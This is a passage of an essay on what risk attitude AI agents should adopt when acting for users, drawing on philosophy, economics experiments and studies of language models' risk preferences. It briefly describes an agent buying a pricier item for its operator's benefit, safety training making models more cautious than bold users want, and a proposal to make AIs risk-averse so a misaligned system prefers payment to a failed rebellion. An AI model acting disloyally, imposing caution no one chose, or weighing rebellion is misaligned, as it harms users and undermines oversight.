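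Buchak thinks that being too bold on someone else's behalf is worse than being too cautious. She holds that when we choose for someone else, we should assume he has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know otherwise. Her example is a driver who picks up a carpool and discovers that the seat belts in the back are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to take them without seat belts, but she needs nobody's permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

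The default would be very cautious. Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak places the limit of reasonable caution close to giving a 50% chance a weight of one sixth. At that weight, a person would give up two thirds of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk. An agent with this default would be too cautious even for Kate, who gives up half.

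Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missed gains are losses too. If a financial planner is more cautious than his client, she is less likely to lose her savings but also less likely to get a high return, and she can reasonably complain about that. At the Schwab portfolios' average returns, $10,000 would grow over thirty years to about $103,000 in the conservative portfolio and $174,000 in the aggressive one. Assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is already risk-averse, so it can't be a neutral reason for a cautious default. The seat belt example doesn't justify a cautious default either. Being late would do the passengers little harm and a crash could kill them, so a risk-neutral driver might well fix the belts too.

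Buchak's principle also limits developers' power, because it requires them to use a person's own attitude to risk once they know it. It supports an agent that starts out cautious and then adapts to its user, rather than one with a fixed attitude. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for both situations, which treats taking a risk for another person as closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

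A developer with millions of users is choosing for a group, and Buchak infers that decisions for groups should follow the most cautious reasonable members. Mogensen objects to this step and to its use for future generations, but not to the default for a single person. He argues that the principle is appealing because it lets us justify a choice to each person it affects. This is a reason to value each person's gamble separately before combining them, as in the −$31,250 calculation, rather than to apply a cautious attitude to the total.

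In Mogensen's example, two people with the same cautious attitude, Afryea and Beom-seok, hold shares in a lottery. Under the first arrangement, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the second, Afryea has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first arrangement. But the two arrangements pay out the same total whichever ticket wins, so someone who looks only at totals has no reason to choose the first.

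The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we have to justify to people our choice of risk function, not each decision we make with it. He would average everyone's risk functions, giving extra weight to those of cautious people. Mogensen answers that this would be a poor defence to offer two people whose shared preference we had just ignored. His answer is persuasive when a decision affects only the people who hold the preference, as is usual for users of a savings app. Mogensen's other main objection concerns people who may never exist, and has little bearing on an agent's users.

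Many current models have a default quite unlike Buchak's. Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models to choose on a person's behalf between a gamble and a sure payment, by estimating which the person would prefer. Five valued the gambles at almost exactly their average payoff. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were clearly more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly more cautious. Opus 5, for example, accepted a sure 7.98 tokens in place of a gamble worth 10 on average when choosing for a person, but required 9.10 when choosing for itself.

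A separate proposal is to make AI systems risk-averse for safety reasons. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training them to prefer, say, a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, so that a system with harmful goals would prefer a small, reliable payment to a rebellion that might fail. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, report promising results from training this trait into models as part of their character. The proposal concerns the AI's attitude to risking its own resources and leaves open how much risk an agent should take with a user's money.

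### Loyalty

A developer that sets an agent's risk attitude may choose one that serves its own interests. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a user who asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did the same would break the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the benefit of the person represented. Riedl and Desai caution that software is not a legal agent and can't be punished like one, but they want developers to build loyalty into their systems.

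Disloyalty about risk would be harder to catch. The shopper could discover the $425 offer and see that she had overpaid by $25. But suppose a travel company earns commission on refundable tickets and makes its assistant slightly too cautious. The assistant will buy more refundable tickets, and each purchase will look prudent. A developer that fears lawsuits over losses has a similar motive to make its agents too cautious.

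Published track records would help by showing how much users spent on refundable tickets and how often they needed them. Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest outside audits and protection for employees who speak up. A developer might reply that a toolmaker, like a hammer manufacturer, owes its customers care but not loyalty. That is a fair reply if the product is sold as a tool with a known risk setting, but not if the company advertises it as an assistant who acts on your behalf.

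### A few firms and millions of decisions

Even a loyal developer would have a great deal of influence. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry about a few companies deciding for millions of people, partly because the public can't vote those companies out and may not be able to find out why their agents acted as they did. The effects could also reach people who don't use agents. If many agents were much bolder than the average person, they could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to compete. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit and careful drivers have to speed to keep up.

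Offering a choice of agents addresses part of this worry, provided the agents differ in their attitudes to risk. The five models that chose by the average when deciding for a human came from five different companies, so a cautious person could switch between them and get much the same treatment. Competition alone may not produce the variety the tool model relies on.

Thoma thinks risk neutrality has a serious drawback, because it moves such decisions from individuals to companies or governments. She doesn't say whether this outweighs the arguments for risk neutrality. But her argument gives companies no special claim to decide. A regulator can also consider the total effect of many choices, and voters can hold it to account more easily than a company.

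## Whether a user's risk attitude can be measured and learned

An agent can match Kate's attitude to risk only if somebody can find out what that attitude is. In the examples so far, Kate squares her probabilities, but no real user could tell a developer that. The developer has to infer a user's attitude from what they do, what they say about themselves or how they answer test questions. In their third paper, Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that choices between gambles, which look like the most precise of these sources, are the least trustworthy.

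### Three ways to learn from a user

Clatterbuck and colleagues pair three training methods with three kinds of data. In imitation learning, the agent observes what a person does and either copies it or works out which goals would explain it. An investment agent could learn this way from Kate's trading app, which records her real investment decisions but may not record which alternatives she considered. If she bought a government bond without ever looking at shares, the agent may infer a dislike of shares that she doesn't have.

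Prompting means giving the agent instructions in ordinary language, based on what the user reports about herself. It takes little effort, but it works only if she knows her own attitude to risk and can describe it. Language models also tend to apply instructions too widely. If Kate asks the agent to be cautious when booking restaurants, it may also plan her travel cautiously and get her to the airport six hours early.

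In preference modelling, the user compares pairs of options, and the developer fits a formula that predicts her answers. Suppose a travel agent offers Kate two journeys. The one with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The one with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so her choice shows how she feels about uncertainty in the travel time. This method can pick up attitudes that people can't put into words. But it needs a lot of answers, and the most informative comparisons are often between options that are almost equally good, which people find the hardest to make.

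### What choices between gambles reveal

Economists have used such comparisons for decades. In a 2002 experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The chance of the higher prize rises by 10 percentage points from each row to the next, so the riskier gamble gradually becomes the better bet. Three of the rows were:

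| Row | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Average payoff of safer minus riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 40% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 50% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | −$0.18 |
| 7 | 70% chance of $2.00, otherwise $1.60 | 70% chance of $3.85, otherwise $0.10 | −$0.85 |

Nate, who is risk-neutral, would switch to the riskier gamble at row 5. Kate would not switch until row 7, if each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Depending on the version of the experiment, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

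Even careful answers give only a rough estimate of a person's risk attitude. Under the same assumption about dollars, someone who switches at row 6 could have a risk function with any power from about 1.16 to 1.57. Restaurant B becomes the better booking at about 1.32, so her answers wouldn't determine which restaurant her agent should book. A longer list would narrow the range, but only if people answered consistently.

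Holt and Laury found that participants were more cautious when they stood to receive the money than when the gambles were imaginary. Raising the stakes made them more cautious with real money but made little difference with imaginary money. An agent that learned from imaginary gambles would therefore tend to take too much risk, especially with large sums. Laboratories usually deal with this by paying participants the outcome of one of their choices, picked at random, but a developer is unlikely to pay every new customer for answering test questions.

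Different tests also give different results for the same person. For example, people are much more cautious when selling gambles than when buying them. Holt and Laury's 2014 review found that even the ranking of people changes from one method to another, so one test might show that Kate is more cautious than Nate while another shows the reverse. A developer could correct for a test that made everyone look bolder, but no adjustment to the scale will fix a change in the ranking.

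People may not have a single risk function. Many buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain with a risk function that has one fixed power. Clatterbuck and colleagues respond that machine learning could fit a person's choices without assuming any particular theory of risk. But a more flexible model is more likely to fit noise, which they give as a reason to avoid finely calibrated models when the data are poor.

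### One general question

Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in a survey by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, which asked about 22,000 people in Germany to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude to risk, and self-reports of this kind predicted choices in experiments with real money. Smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation were also informative.

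The survey also asked about particular areas of life, including driving, health, careers and money. Answers for different areas had correlations of about 0.5, and a single underlying component accounted for about 60% of the variation. These two figures are largely the same finding, because if five measures all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, a single component will account for exactly 60% of their variation.

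If the answers follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 means that about a third of the people who are more cautious than average about driving will be less cautious than average about money. The true correlation could be lower, because people who answer several similar questions in one sitting may repeat their earlier answers. Holt and Laury's review found little evidence that choices in gambling tasks explain people's reported willingness to take everyday risks. This is in tension with Dohmen and colleagues' results, although a question can predict differences between large groups and still predict one person's behavior poorly.

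### Five classes of user

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose to start from the general question and refine the result:

1. The user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
2. The developer puts her in one of five classes.
3. She gets an agent designed for that class.
4. Experts, or a formula, rank the possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, and the agent takes actions that suit its class.
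5. The agent adjusts to her behaviour and feedback within its own domain. What it learns about her layovers has no effect on her investments.

If her behaviour clearly contradicts her rating, the system can move her to another class. For international flights, the classes might work like this:

| Class | Rating | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk aversion | 0–1 | 6 hours |
| Additional risk aversion | 2–3 | 4 hours |
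| Default (average aversion) | 4–6 | 3 hours |
| Additional risk love | 7–8 | 2 hours |
| Extreme risk love | 9–10 | 1 hour |

The times are illustrations, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for research on whether the scheme works. One difficulty is that the right time to arrive also depends on how much a person hates waiting and how bad it would be for her to miss the flight. Somebody with a rating of 2 who is flying to a beach may want to arrive later than somebody with a rating of 8 who is flying to a wedding. The fifth step also has the same problem as the case of Kate and Tate, who both eat at restaurant B but for different reasons.

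Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the likely success of such schemes supports the tool model, because the developer designs the five agents in advance. But the user's own rating, from 0 to 10, determines which agent she gets, and her behaviour then corrects that rating. A rating corrected in this way looks like the kind of best guess that Thoma's deferential answer allows, so someone persuaded by every argument for the proxy model could adopt the whole scheme.

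The evidence on measurement therefore supports coarse over fine calibration more clearly than it supports tools over proxies. Coarse calibration may also leave the user only slightly worse off. If a diner's true power is 1.4 and her agent treats it as 1.3, the agent will send her to restaurant A, which is worth 3.79 by her own standard, instead of B, which is worth 4. Small calibration errors change a decision only when the user is nearly indifferent between the options. Large errors, such as treating Kate as Nate, are more serious, but a rough classification may prevent most of them.

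Evidence that users do better with agents whose risk attitudes differ from their own would support the tool model more strongly. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for future research.

### The attitudes that models start with

A developer who knows what Kate wants must still get an agent to act on it, and the language model behind the agent will already have its own risk attitude. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five standard tests, including the question about willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average ratings on that question ranged from 0 to 8.11. The results only partly support the paper's description of each model's attitude as remarkably stable. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models' original ranking explained 73% to 95% of the variation in the new ranking on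 a realistic investment task, but only 45% to 64% on two laboratory gambles.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in average return and volatility. All 12 were risk-averse, but to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Alibaba's Qwen3 8B would switch from a portfolio with an average annual return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% to one with a standard deviation of 30% if the average return were about 1.6 percentage points higher. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B would require an average return about 7.8 points higher to make the same switch.

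Irrelevant details also affected the choices. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others often shifted the relative odds of choosing each of the original two. A shopping site could in principle exploit this by adding inferior offers to its list. Buchanan and Foster found universal risk aversion, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the newest models are close to risk-neutral. The results may differ because Buchanan and Foster tested mainly older models, such as GPT-4o, and made them answer at once without reasoning.

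A person who is cautious about money may not be as cautious about health, and the same may be true of models. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a simulated drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care and investing money. Participants also rated the danger, so the researchers could separate misjudging a risk from being willing to take it. Five of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two falls to 0.33, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

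Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. This comparison is weak because a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of a hundred. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares 100 agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people in a foraging game with predators. The agents' risk preferences had a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.33 for the people. It is perhaps surprising that the agents varied this much, since they were all copies of one model with no persona. A developer that wants agents as varied as its users will still have to create that variety.

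Safety training can make it harder for an agent to adopt a user's attitude to risk. Ouyang and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models stayed more cautious even when told to be risk-loving. For a bold user like Nate, this caution would act as a guardrail that nobody had decided to impose, and a model update could tighten it without his knowledge.

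### Getting a model to adopt someone else's attitude

Telling a model to be cautious or bold changes what it does. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.6 with neutral instructions, 14.7 with cautious ones and 42.2 with aggressive ones. Intermediate attitudes are harder to produce by prompting. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), a system of agents for choosing shares, instructions to be risk-seeking produced nearly the same output as instructions to be risk-neutral.

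A bigger problem is that a model may act cautiously when a cautious person would behave no differently from anyone else. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports a test with sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Without special instructions, the models underbid by 2.67 on average. Instructions to be risk-averse increased the shortfall to 4.71, and instructions to be risk-seeking led Claude to overbid by 8.40. If Kate's agent underbid because she is cautious, it would lose auctions she wanted to win, with no benefit to her.

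Models can also try to infer a person's risk attitude from a description. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this with 400 personas invented by another language model. Llama 3 8B classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Liu and colleagues take the direction of this difference as a sign of success, because human studies also find women more cautious on average. But applied to an individual woman, the difference is closer to a stereotype, and the personas have no real attitudes to check the model's answers against. When the same model chose between gambles and sure payments as each persona, the difference between men and women almost disappeared.

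Further training on statements matched to each persona's supposed attitude to risk helped somewhat. For personas who liked risk, the weight Llama put on losses relative to gains fell from 0.42 to 0.16, but its attitude to gains hardly changed. The training labels came from the models' own classifications, so any stereotypes in them would have carried over into the trained models.

Wang and colleagues tried something closer to learning from a user's record. They put up to 40 sample choices in the prompt and asked the model to choose in the same way. Adding more examples did not improve its predictions. Training the model further worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the desired choice, matched 58% to 97% of new choices. Direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the desired choice over the rejected one, matched 85% to 98% and outperformed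 supervised fine-tuning in 32 of 36 comparisons. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models may learn better from examples in a prompt.

The training mostly affected attitudes to financial risk, with smaller changes in areas such as health and recreation. Wang and colleagues treat this as a limit on how far the training generalises. It would be an advantage for Clatterbuck and colleagues' proposal, because they want an agent's learning to stay within one domain.

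Fine-tuning can also be very precise. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 afterwards. They state that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. Their own standard errors put both targets outside those intervals, though the misses are too small to matter much in practice.

The researchers chose these target formulas themselves rather than deriving them from real users. Wang and colleagues expect a developer to obtain the formula by surveying the person or company that will use the model, but Holt and Laury's results make that step doubtful. Finding out what Kate's attitude is currently seems to be the less reliable step, since researchers can already train a model to follow a known attitude closely.

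*Agentic Interactions*, a 2025 study by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, examined agents that negotiated for buyers and sellers using instructions written by real people. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and the differences were related to who had written each agent's instructions. The study was about bargaining in general, but it suggests that agents need not make everyone behave alike. According to an excerpt on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025), people differed considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue their aims. If agents learn risk attitudes from users' instructions, people who write better instructions will get better proxies.

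### When the agent and its user face different losses

An agent with exactly the right attitude to risk can still take the wrong risks. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that make repeated choices and must stop if their resources run out. The user may be much less exposed to this failure than the agent, and the difference can make the agent more cautious or more reckless than the user would like.

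For example, suppose Nate gives an agent $300 and ten rounds of trading. In each round it can gain $80 for certain or flip a coin that wins $500 or loses $300, for an average gain of $100. Nate has plenty of other money and is willing to replace any losses, so he would want the agent to flip every time and gain $1,000 on average. But if the agent loses the first flip, it has no money left and has to stop. It can make $800 by playing safe throughout, while starting with a flip would make it at most $550 on average. So the agent plays safe in the first round, even though it is as risk-neutral as Nate. Better data about Nate's attitude would not change this, so the developer would have to let the agent ask him for more money, or train it to treat running out of money as no worse than it is for him.
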